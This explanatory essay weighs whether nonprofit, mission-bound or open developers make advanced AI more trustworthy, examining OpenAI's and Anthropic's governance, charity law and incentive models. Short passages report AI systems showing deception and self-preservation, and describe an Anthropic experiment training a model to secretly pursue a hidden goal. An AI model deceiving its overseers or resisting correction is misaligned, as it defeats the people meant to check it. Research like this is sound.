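# Should advanced AI be built by open, nonprofit or mission-bound developers? The debate and its bearing on public trust

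## What open, nonprofit and mission-bound developers are

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Nearly all profess a public purpose. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares statements from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all promise, in nearly the same words, AI that benefits humanity. The arrangements behind these promises differ considerably. Some developers are charities, or answer to one. Some have written a purpose into their founding documents that limits what their owners may do. Others publish their models so that anyone can examine and run them. Scholars, regulators and developers disagree about whether any of these arrangements makes advanced AI safer than ordinary companies under adequate law would, or gives the public better grounds for trust.

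Suppose a developer finishes a model, and its engineers then discover that, with the right prompts, it will help a stranger break into a hospital's computers. The repair will take three months, and the delay will cost a billion dollars in sales. In most organisations, the chief executive decides whether to release the model anyway, and answers to a board of directors. The law for each type of organisation determines who chooses those directors, who would profit from the sales, what reasons the directors may consider, and who can object if they choose badly.

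### Who decides, and for whom

In an ordinary company the stockholders elect the directors, may remove them, and alone have the right to sue them for failing in their duties. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which explains the company's governance, describes these rules as the default it wanted to depart from. The stockholders also take the profit. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Its law lets ordinary directors consider other people's interests only as far as this serves the stockholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court holds Revlon duties don’t apply to PBC in change of control* (2026). Such a board may still hold back the faulty model. It can reason that a scandal would cost more than a billion dollars, and courts seldom second-guess such business judgments. But the board has to justify the decision by its effect on the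 company's value, and that justification is weakest where the harm would fall on people who will never be customers and never sue.

One person may also control most of the stockholders' votes. Many technology companies issue two or more classes of stock, so that the founders keep most of the votes while the public buys most of the shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had such a structure. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI early in 2026, gives Musk and a few other insiders ten votes per share and the public one, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company* puts Musk's share of the votes before the offering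 at roughly 85%. At a company like that, the chief executive who decides about the faulty model also has enough votes to replace the board.

A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to owners or insiders. Lawyers call this ban the nondistribution constraint, and in Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, the law professor Dammann treats it as what separates a nonprofit from every kind of business. A nonprofit has no stockholders to elect its board, and the sitting directors often choose their successors. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the 2023 leadership crisis at OpenAI, reports that a majority of directors on the company's original board could add or remove members, and that the board answered only to itself.

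The directors of a nonprofit must serve its mission. The mission's intended beneficiaries have no vote, and in Delaware the state's attorney general represents them. For OpenAI, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). If a nonprofit board delays a faulty model and gives up a billion dollars in revenue, no owner loses money, but the nonprofit has less to spend on staff and computers. Its board therefore faces less financial pressure than a company's, but still faces some.

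A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Delaware introduced the form in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, ordinary company law applies except where the special rules change it, so stockholders still elect the board and take the profit.

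Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for the first time on these duties, in a dispute over a financing that could raise two investors' holdings from about 25% of a company to nearly 85%. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value for its stockholders, but the court held that PBC directors must balance all three interests even then, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). The court dismissed the stockholders' claims because the statute protects any balancing decision that is informed, disinterested and not beyond all reason.

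A PBC's board could therefore delay the faulty model purely for the sake of the hospitals. It could also release the model, if it took some care with the paperwork. The statute attaches no weights to the three interests, and *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, an article by a nonprofit scholar in The Conversation, points out that the board itself decides how to weigh them. The hospitals could not sue over the balance, because the directors owe them no duty in that respect. Only stockholders can sue, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic concedes that its own PBC status permits directors to consider the public without making them accountable to it.

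Anthropic added a purpose trust, in which trustees hold property to advance a stated aim rather than to benefit particular people. The trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, shares the company's aim, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees hold one special share. It pays them nothing but lets them elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, while the seven founders control most other stockholder votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which draws on the company's prospectus. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors.

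Under the trust, ordinary stockholders still receive the profit and directors must still strike the same three-way balance, but the trust changes who can dismiss directors for striking it badly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus gives the trustees no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. If management meant to release the faulty model, the trustees' formal remedy would be to replace directors until the board stopped the release. This would work only if the trustees learned of the fault in time.

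At OpenAI, a charity has the role that a trust has at Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and can replace them. It does this through special voting rights that do not depend on how much of the Group it owns. When the current structure took effect in October 2025, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Most of any profit can therefore go to private owners, while the Foundation must use its share for its mission. The Foundation's equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion on the last day of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

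On ordinary business, the Group's directors balance three interests, as the directors of any PBC do. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI records that on safety and security they may consider only the mission. A committee of the Foundation's board can also halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. On paper, then, OpenAI's directors could not consider the billion dollars in a safety decision, and the attorneys general of two states could object if they did.

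The strength of this formal safeguard depends on who sits on each board. At first, all but one of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, chair of the safety committee, who attends the Group's board meetings without a vote. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano on the same terms. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

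### What an outsider can check

These rules all concern people inside the organisation or close to it, while openness affects what everyone else can do with its models. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Whoever has the weights can run the model. A closed developer keeps them on its own machines, so outsiders can send the model questions and study the answers but cannot look inside it. The developer may also change the model from one week to the next.

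An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* explains that users can adapt such a model by training it further on their own data. A hospital's security team that suspected a fault in the model could test its copy for as long as it liked, without asking permission, and study which internal calculations produce the fault. But if the developer had not published the training data, the team could not tell whether the fault came from a particular batch of data, or whether the model scored well on safety tests because the test questions were in its training data.

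To answer such questions, an outsider also needs to know how the system was built. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. Developers may withhold data they cannot lawfully share if they describe it fully.

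Fully open developers publish the data as well. In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research laboratory in Seattle, released *Olmo 3* with every stage of the model's development and the means to trace the model back to its training data. In September 2026 IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, published six models with their training data, code and intermediate versions. IFM's founder, Eric Xing, said that researchers could retrace the development and reproduce the results, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. The largest model has 375 billion parameters, so few outsiders could afford to repeat its training in full, though many could inspect the data.

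Developers use the word "open" loosely. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are both available for download, but The Decoder reported when the new definition appeared that neither met it. Critics call marketing a model as open source while restricting its licence "openwashing". Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, count this practice among the reasons the terms remain muddled. Even full publication is a limited check on a developer, because it covers only the models the developer chose to release. It gives outsiders no information about the models the developer kept or what the board knew. A developer that finds a fault after publication also cannot recall the copies.

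### Openness, profit and mission lock

Openness concerns what a developer publishes, while nonprofit status concerns who may take the surplus. The two are separate, though people often link them in phrases such as "open nonprofit" and "closed corporation". A mission lock is a legal arrangement meant to stop owners or managers from dropping or overriding the organisation's stated purpose.

Developers combine these properties in different ways. Alibaba, a listed Chinese internet company, works for its shareholders' profit but publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models. Ai2 is a nonprofit that publishes nearly everything, most recently in a week of releases it announced on November 30, 2026. Anthropic has a mission lock and outside investors, and it keeps its models closed. OpenAI's combination has changed over time. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to make its findings public, but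 it withheld the weights of GPT-4 in 2023, when a nonprofit board still had full control. It changed its legal form two years later.

The separation is imperfect because nonprofit status brings some mission lock with it. A nonprofit's assets must stay dedicated to its purpose, as the law professor Dorff told Engadget. A founder's control protects a mission from other stockholders for as long as the founder believes in it. This can be mistaken for a mission lock, but it doesn't stop the founder from abandoning the mission.

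The table shows how eight developers stand in December 2026.

| Developer | Legal form | Mission lock | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | None | Gemma weights; keeps its leading Gemini models closed |
| Meta | Ordinary listed company; Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry extra votes | None | Weights of the Llama series |
| OpenAI | PBC under a charity's control | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board | Weights of two gpt-oss models (2025); keeps its leading models closed |
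| Anthropic | PBC, listed since November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most directors | No weights |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed company under Elon Musk's voting control | None | Weights of some older Grok models; keeps its leading ones closed |
| Mistral | Privately held French company | None known | Weights of many models |
| Alibaba | Listed Chinese company | None | Weights of many Qwen models |
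| Ai2 | Nonprofit | Nonprofit law ties its assets to its purpose | Weights, code and training data |

Lévesque classes Alphabet as a traditional for-profit corporation, which supports Google's entry under mission lock. DeepMind's website says it aims to benefit humanity, but that statement gives nobody the power to remove a director who ignores it.

People take four positions on which of these arrangements, if any, the public should rely on. Supporters of nonprofit control want a body that no investor owns to make the final decisions. Supporters of mission-bound companies think a business can raise the necessary money and still accept legal limits on what its owners may demand. Advocates of open release would rather let outsiders inspect and run the models than depend on a developer's board. Sceptics of all three say that how a developer is set up matters little and that binding law or public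 ownership is needed. They disagree on five questions: whether anyone can pay for frontier AI without investors who expect a profit; whether a developer's safeguards hold under financial or competitive pressure; who can enforce a mission when the people in charge neglect it; whether developers with different legal forms behave differently; and whether the public trusts one form more than another, which is separate from whether that form deserves trust.

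## The case for nonprofit control

A customer who buys access to an AI model can see whether it writes good code, but not whether the developer's engineers had time to finish looking for dangerous behaviour before the release. Customers of hospitals, nursing homes and schools, where nonprofits are common, have the same kind of problem. Scholars have long studied it, and their explanation of why nonprofits do well in these fields is the economic part of the case for putting a nonprofit in charge of advanced AI.

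The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the best-known explanation in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Buyers sometimes cannot judge what they are paying for, so they cannot bargain over it or hold the seller to a promise. Hansmann called this contract failure. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) gives the example of a patient who needs emergency care and has no time to compare hospitals. A for-profit hospital can skimp on care and pay the savings to its owners. A nonprofit hospital can skimp too, but the nondistribution constraint bars it from paying out profits to the people who control it, so the patient has less to fear.

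### How a ban on payouts changes incentives

The economists Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned this idea into a model. A founder sells one unit of a good, collects the price P, and only then decides on its quality, q. Buyers cannot sue over poor quality because no court could verify it. Supplying quality q costs c(q), and each further improvement costs more than the last. Poor quality also costs the founder something other than cash, either a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. The model sets this cost at b for every unit by which quality falls short of a benchmark, Q. A founder who owns the firm keeps the profit and ends up with

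P − c(q) − b(Q − q).

The founder of a nonprofit can take the surplus only as perquisites, such as better offices, longer holidays or lighter work. These are worth less than cash, since anyone with cash could buy them or something better. If a dollar of perquisites is worth only d dollars to the founder, where d is less than one, the founder ends up with

d × [P − c(q)] − b(Q − q).

Each founder keeps improving quality until the next unit costs more than it is worth to them. The owner stops when that unit costs b. The nonprofit's founder continues until it costs b/d, which is more, because a dollar saved by stopping earlier is worth only d to them. The nonprofit therefore delivers better quality even when both founders are equally selfish. Buyers foresee this and pay the nonprofit more, and a selfish founder will choose the nonprofit form if the higher price makes up for having to take the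 profit as perquisites.

Suppose skipping a safety test would save a developer $100 million, but the person deciding expects a loss of reputation equivalent to losing $50 million. An owner keeps the whole saving, so they come out $50 million ahead and skip the test. A nonprofit manager can benefit from the saving only through perks worth, say, $30 million. Skipping the test would leave the manager $20 million worse off, so the manager runs it.

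With these figures, the legal form changes the decision only when the expected loss is between $30 million and $100 million. If nobody is likely to trace the harm back to the developer, the expected loss might be only $10 million, and the nonprofit manager would skip the test too.

Equity held by managers and staff can reverse the result. Glaeser and Shleifer do not discuss this case, but their reasoning extends to it easily. Suppose a nonprofit controls a company, and the managers and staff who decide about the test own 40% of it. Their shares now give them $40 million of the saving. If they take the other $60 million as perquisites, still worth 30 cents on the dollar to them, they gain another $18 million. Their total gain of $58 million exceeds the $50 million they lose, so they skip the test. They would do the same with any stake above about 29%.

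This matters for OpenAI, whose employees hold shares in the OpenAI Group. Control by a charity does little to change the incentives of staff who own shares, so restraint has to come from directors who own none and will overrule those staff. Glaeser and Shleifer observe that nonprofits often choose directors who have little interest in perks, ideally donors. OpenAI adopted a rule with a similar aim in 2019, when it first took investors' money. According to the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

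The model also helps to explain why frontier developers seldom stay nonprofit. The founder of a very profitable firm is unlikely to choose nonprofit status, because it would mean giving up too much money. The promise of quality also fails if the founder can convert the nonprofit into an ordinary company and keep the profits. Glaeser and Shleifer, writing about hospitals and schools, thought American law made the commitment fairly credible because it restricts what a converted firm may do with the money, though they noted some abuses. The more money people expect advanced AI to make, the more a developer stands to gain by escaping the commitment.

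Nonprofit status in the economic model also protects only customers, while the worst harms from advanced AI could fall on other people. A patient will pay more for a hospital that doesn't skimp, but a company that buys an AI system may care little whether the system could help somebody else build a weapon. If buyers don't value the hidden quality, a nonprofit can't charge more for it, and no founder in the economic model chooses to set up a nonprofit. Even a conscientious founder does better by owning a for-profit firm, supplying as much quality as conscience demands and keeping the profits.

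Donors could fill this gap, because they may care about people who are not customers. In Glaeser and Shleifer's account, a donation to a nonprofit improves quality because managers who already have plenty of perks gain less from cutting another corner, while a donation to an ordinary firm enriches the owner without changing quality. Ira Ellman had argued in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982) that the theory of contract failure fits donors much better than customers. OpenAI raised $130.5 million from donors as a nonprofit, and a legal dispute later arose over what it owed the public in return.

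### A duty that money cannot replace

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to transfer control of its business from its nonprofit to a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would receive shares and use its wealth for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. In April 2025 the open letter *Not for Private Gain* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

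Page Hedley, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, wrote most of the letter with Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. More than 30 people signed it, including ten former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates: the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Glaeser and Shleifer had built their model partly on Hart's work on incomplete contracts. In a separate statement, Hart called the proposed change dangerous.

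The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk also signed the letter. He is a prominent critic of the idea that company boards will reliably protect anyone besides stockholders. His signature is consistent with that view, because the letter concerns what a charity's directors owe the public.

The legal argument begins with OpenAI's founding documents, which state its purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity and rule out "the private gain of any person". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose, so the signatories argue that success in the race to build it cannot justify weakening the duty to humanity.

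Charity law limits what the nonprofit may do with its control of the company. California's courts have held that a charity must use contributions for the purpose they were given for, even if another use would also do good. A large fund for schools and clinics therefore could not substitute for control. The signatories argue that the nonprofit also could not sell its control and spend the money on safe AI, because no sum could now buy as much influence over the technology. They compare the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling the Manhattan Project to a company in 1943 to fund other good causes.

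*Not for Private Gain* cites a precedent in a footnote. The Milton Hershey School Trust, which supports a school for low-income children, held a controlling interest in the chocolate maker Hershey Foods and tried to sell it in 2002. Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to block the sale, and the court found that even a premium for control would not make up for what the trust would lose. Hwang and Lund cite a 2008 critique by Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, who argue that blocking the sale kept the trust's money in a single company and reduced social welfare. But OpenAI's nonprofit had a stronger reason to refuse a sale than the Hershey trust did. It needed control of the technology itself to carry out its purpose, while the trust could support its school just as well with the proceeds of a sale.

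The signatories also objected that the change would shift enforcement from the two attorneys general to stockholders, who would usually gain from giving more weight to profit.

OpenAI replied that its rivals could offer investors and staff ordinary shares, and that its own structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. The signatories answered that the board could already consider those interests whenever doing so served the mission. The economist Luigi Zingales, who also signed, doubted that the structure had much hindered fundraising, since investors could still earn up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI told other critics of the plan that it was strengthening the nonprofit, not selling it, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*.

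Obsolete, though sympathetic to the letter, suggested that the nonprofit might serve its mission better by trading control for money. If OpenAI slowed down for safety, other developers could overtake it, whereas an independent nonprofit with $150 billion could campaign for binding rules on all developers. This seriously challenges the claim that no price would be enough, although OpenAI had not offered to fund such a campaign.

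The signatories wanted the attorneys general to do more than block the plan. They asked for:

- answers to 13 questions, including what had changed since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the existing safeguards to Congress in 2023;
- a continued cap on investors' profits, with the excess going to the public;
- nonprofit ownership of any AGI that OpenAI built;
- a board whose majority had no financial interest in the company, with its own staff, budget and access to information;
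- the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision.

They won part of this, since the nonprofit kept its power to appoint the company's directors.

The legal argument applies only to an organisation that has accepted charitable obligations, and the signatories concede that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly. Their moral argument is broader. They quote Altman as saying that a successful developer might capture "all future value in the universe", and that no single group of investors should have it. If he is even roughly right, this counts against private ownership of any company that builds AGI, including one that never took a donation.

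### What nonprofit developers have produced

Three nonprofits show what such organisations do with AI today. None is a frontier developer, largely because none has the money to be one.

The Allen Institute for AI has gone furthest in building complete models that others can study, with *Olmo 3*, which it published in full. EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online group of volunteers and became a nonprofit institute in 2023. That year its researchers published *Pythia*, a family of 16 models trained on the same data in the same order, with 154 saved stages for each, so that others could study when during training a model memorises a text or gains an ability. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the *Common Pile*, eight terabytes of openly licensed or public domain text, along with two models trained on it. A company has less reason to do such work, because its competitors benefit from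 it as much as anyone.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded LawZero in Montreal after concluding that private laboratories were moving quickly towards AGI and that their systems already showed signs of deception and self-preservation. Developers usually train a model to imitate human writing and then reward it for answers that people approve of. Bengio's team thinks both steps can give a model goals nobody intended. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the alternative the team is trying to design, a "Scientist AI" that only estimates how likely things are.

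The design has two main parts. The system learns to distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true", so that it can explain human writing without adopting the writers' aims. The training also never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world, which removes the usual incentive to manipulate people. A paper released in July 2026 argues mathematically that, under stated conditions, this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To cause serious harm, the system would have to lie consistently across many answers, and the training penalises that inaccuracy. Bengio's team has proposed experiments to test the assumptions on which the argument depends. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or more capable agents built on top of the predictor.

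*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) profiled LawZero, whose leaders still hoped to create a safe model, the Scientist AI. Critics think it may come too late to matter because frontier systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio's team also proposes to use it as a guardrail that checks what other developers' models do and blocks harmful actions. A nonprofit could then influence frontier AI without paying to build a frontier model, provided that the companies building those models agreed to use its guardrail.

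This work is good evidence that nonprofits can do valuable AI research. But none of the three has had to decide whether to delay a product worth billions of dollars, so their work is weak evidence that nonprofit control would last at a frontier developer.

### Boards, prestige and competence

Critics of nonprofit control object first that when directors choose their own successors, nobody outside the board can vote them out. Hwang and Lund acknowledge that state attorneys general generally lack the resources and incentives to watch nonprofits closely, and that donors often monitor them too little. Stockholders have their faults, but they have a reason to keep watch because their own money is at stake.

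Hwang and Lund reply that a sincere purpose can do some of what stockholders do. It gives managers a clear direction, motivates staff, and gives employees and other supporters a standard by which to object when managers stray. A purpose is more credible when the organisation gives up profit for it, so nonprofits start with an advantage. They cite Carlsberg and IKEA, both controlled by charitable foundations, as evidence that businesses can thrive without ordinary stockholder control. Contract failure cannot explain these companies' success, because customers can judge the quality of beer and furniture for themselves.

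The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks. The Carlsberg Foundation spends its dividends on scientific research, so higher profits at the brewery serve its mission. A nonprofit that controls a frontier developer must sometimes stop the company from making money, and staff who own shares are less likely to object when the nonprofit fails to do this. Hwang and Lund also apply their theory to Anthropic, so it supports insulating a developer from its investors more than it supports control by charities in particular.

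Critics of nonprofit control can also point to OpenAI's record, and much of their evidence appears in *Not for Private Gain*, which defends that control. It cites reports that the company rushed safety tests to meet a release date and broke a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team, all while a nonprofit was in control. It argues that the authorities can enforce a legal duty, and that removing the duty would make matters worse. This is a sound reason to keep the duty, but it concedes that a nonprofit board may not be enough without an active attorney general. According to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, investors reportedly balked at leaving the board in control when it used its power to dismiss Altman briefly in 2023.

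Managers may also want things that the nondistribution constraint does not restrict, such as fame. Suppose skipping the safety test would let the nonprofit manager release a famous model before anyone else, and the fame is worth $25 million to them. With perquisites worth $30 million, the manager gains $55 million by skipping the test. This exceeds the expected loss of $50 million, so the manager skips it.

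*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, makes a similar argument about effort. Careful work is tiring, so nonprofit and for-profit managers both gain by avoiding it, and both will cheat. Nonprofit status is also a poor signal of quality, because an inefficient provider gives up little by renouncing profits it would never have made. But fame and leisure tempt owners too, and owners can also keep the cash. In the example, the nonprofit manager still gains $55 million from skipping the test, while an owner would gain $125 million. The objection shows that the nonprofit manager's weaker temptation may still be strong enough to lead to cheating. At a frontier developer, where managers compete to release first, prestige is probably the larger part of that temptation.

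In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it. This promise is one remedy for the pursuit of prestige, and a company that owes its investors a return could hardly make it. But OpenAI's own leaders would decide whether a rival qualified, and they would have the most prestige to lose.

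Good intentions also don't make a board competent. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the manager knows what quality is and decides whether to pay for it. But a director who doesn't understand a safety test may approve a bad one in good faith, whatever the developer's legal form. Research by Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen, which Hwang and Lund cite, found that companies owned by foundations perform about as well as those owned by investors, so nonprofit boards can evidently oversee ordinary businesses. But judging a new AI model takes technical knowledge that few directors have. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit on the OpenAI Foundation's board, have that knowledge, but they still depend on the company's staff for much of what they learn about a model before its release.

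## The case for companies legally bound to a mission

Anthropic's seven founders all worked at OpenAI while a nonprofit controlled it. When they left to start their own developer, they set it up as a company, and their reasons have become the usual case for mission-bound developers. The argument is that frontier models cost more than donors will fund, so only a company can raise the money, and that a developer has to be at the frontier to do the most useful safety research and to influence its rivals. People who accept both claims conclude that a cautious group should found a company and bind it by law to its purpose, so that investors cannot later make it drop that purpose.

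Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, about a thousand times what donors gave OpenAI as a nonprofit, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the company's prospectus.

In 2023, for example, a Vox reporter watched Anthropic's staff plan an experiment on deception (*The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*). Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wanted to train a version of Claude, the company's model, to answer questions helpfully while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team would then reward the model in the usual way for answers that people approve of, and see whether the deception survived. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, thought the training might remove a crude deception because it was inefficient. A subtler deception might survive, and researchers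 can find out only by testing a model capable of it.

Outsiders can now run experiments like this on open-weight models that somebody else paid to train. But they cannot use those models to study abilities that only the newest closed models have. The argument still holds for those abilities, which are the ones that worry safety researchers most.

The claim about influence is harder to assess. A leading developer can show that careful products sell, and legislators will listen to it about what is technically feasible. Anthropic said in 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place". The critic Nathan Calvin listed this remark among the things the company had done that troubled him, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, another of Mowshowitz's posts. To stay first, a developer has to keep up with its rivals. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic plans to use AI to speed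 up its own AI research, expects to lose to competitors if it doesn't, and will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

A developer that must lead the field to do good can justify almost any risk its rivals are taking. Its managers have spent years trying to lead, so they are poorly placed to decide when leading no longer serves the mission. The case for mission-bound companies therefore depends on whether the law can give that decision to someone else.

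### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

Besides balancing profit against the public's interests, the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must report on their progress. Under the Delaware Code, they owe stockholders a statement at least once every two years, which must contain:

- the objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of the people affected;
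- the standards it uses to measure progress;
- factual information, based on those standards, about whether the company met the objectives;
- the board's assessment of its own success.

The board chooses the objectives and standards, then assesses the company's performance against them itself. It need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless the company's charter or bylaws require it. If a PBC released the faulty model that endangered hospitals, its board could measure the company's effect on hospitals by how many of them use its models to draft patient records, and report excellent results for the two-year period.

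Directors also face little personal risk if they strike the balance badly. If they have no conflict of interest, the statute does not treat the failure as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise, so a company can shield them from paying damages.

A PBC can abandon its status fairly easily. Delaware sets no special vote for this, so, as with an ordinary charter amendment, the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it, unless the charter requires a larger vote. Under the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), an ordinary company needed the approval of two-thirds of its voting stock to become a PBC, and a PBC needed the same to stop being one. Delaware's legislature repealed both requirements in 2020.

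Elon Musk's xAI began in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form, but gave up the status by May 2024 without announcing it. The public found out in August 2025, when CNBC reported the change from state records. Musk later merged xAI into SpaceX, which he had moved to Texas after a Delaware court struck down his Tesla pay package, as Whitehead recounts in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*. A higher court has since reversed that ruling.

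xAI had a dominant founder and no independent body with a say over its board, so nobody with the power to stop the change had much reason to. Its history is good evidence that the status offers little protection by itself. It is weaker evidence against a company that has added something to the status, as Anthropic has.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

By the time Anthropic went public in November 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's single share was part of a five-class share structure that separates the right to profits from the right to vote.

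| Class | Holder | Right to profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, employees and investors, including the public | Yes | One per share; together 49.9% of general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon, and a public benefit fund | Yes | None on general matters |
| T | The Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes the Class T directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of general votes |
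| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters only |

Class N stock generally becomes Class A when a holder transfers it to an unrelated buyer, according to NDTV Profit. The public benefit fund will receive at least 5% of Anthropic's stock and won't vote in shareholder elections because it will hold that stock as Class N. Employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, Mowshowitz found.

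In The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer compared the seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and found that the first left control with the Trust and had no founders' share. A later draft added one, a single Class F share with a fixed 50.1% of the vote on everything put to stockholders generally, however many new shares Anthropic sells.

A majority of the founders decides how to cast the Class F vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Suppose stockholders have 1,000 votes in all, and a pension fund proposes that Anthropic hire outside experts to test every model before release. Every Class A holder supports the proposal, which gives it 499 votes. Four of the seven founders oppose it, so all 501 votes of the Class F share go against it, and the proposal fails. The public holds somewhat less than 49.9% of the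 vote, because the founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares.

If one founder had left and the other six had split evenly, the pension fund would instead have won unanimously, because in a deadlock the Class F votes are cast in the same proportions as everyone else's.

**Electing the board.** The board has seven seats. The Trust elects three directors, and the other stockholders, in practice the founders, elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh but can't appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, according to *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* from the news aggregator HeadTopics. Mowshowitz also noticed that one of the Trust's four seats works differently from the rest.

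This is the most important detail in the arrangement. Suppose management wants to release the faulty model and the board votes on it. The three directors elected by stockholders and the seventh director vote for release, and the Trust's three vote against, so the release goes ahead by four votes to three. Replacing its own three directors would not help the Trust, since they already vote against release. It would have to replace the seventh, which requires the agreement of a committee on which the founders are likely to have the most influence.

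Anthropic can arrange the committee this way because it is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Listed companies must normally leave nominations to independent directors, but a company controlled by one holder or group is exempt. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, Reuters reported in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. She is a founder, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Reuters traced the exemption to the Trust's power over the board, a power meant to restrain management. If so, that power has helped put a manager on the committee that can veto the Trust's choice.

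According to *Anthropic IPO: Oversubscription proves appetite, not understanding*, a column in Singapore's Business Times, the Class F share has no expiry date but lapses if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days and a further 450-day transition then ends, or earlier if a supermajority of the founders gives it up. If a fifth founder left on January 1, 2030, bringing the number below three, the share would lapse in late June 2031. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the share, so fewer people would control it as founders left. With three left, two of them could cast 50.1% of the general vote.

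The employees' Class E shares lapse with it, but the Trust keeps its seats. The board then divides into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, so outside investors can replace only about a third of the directors in any year.

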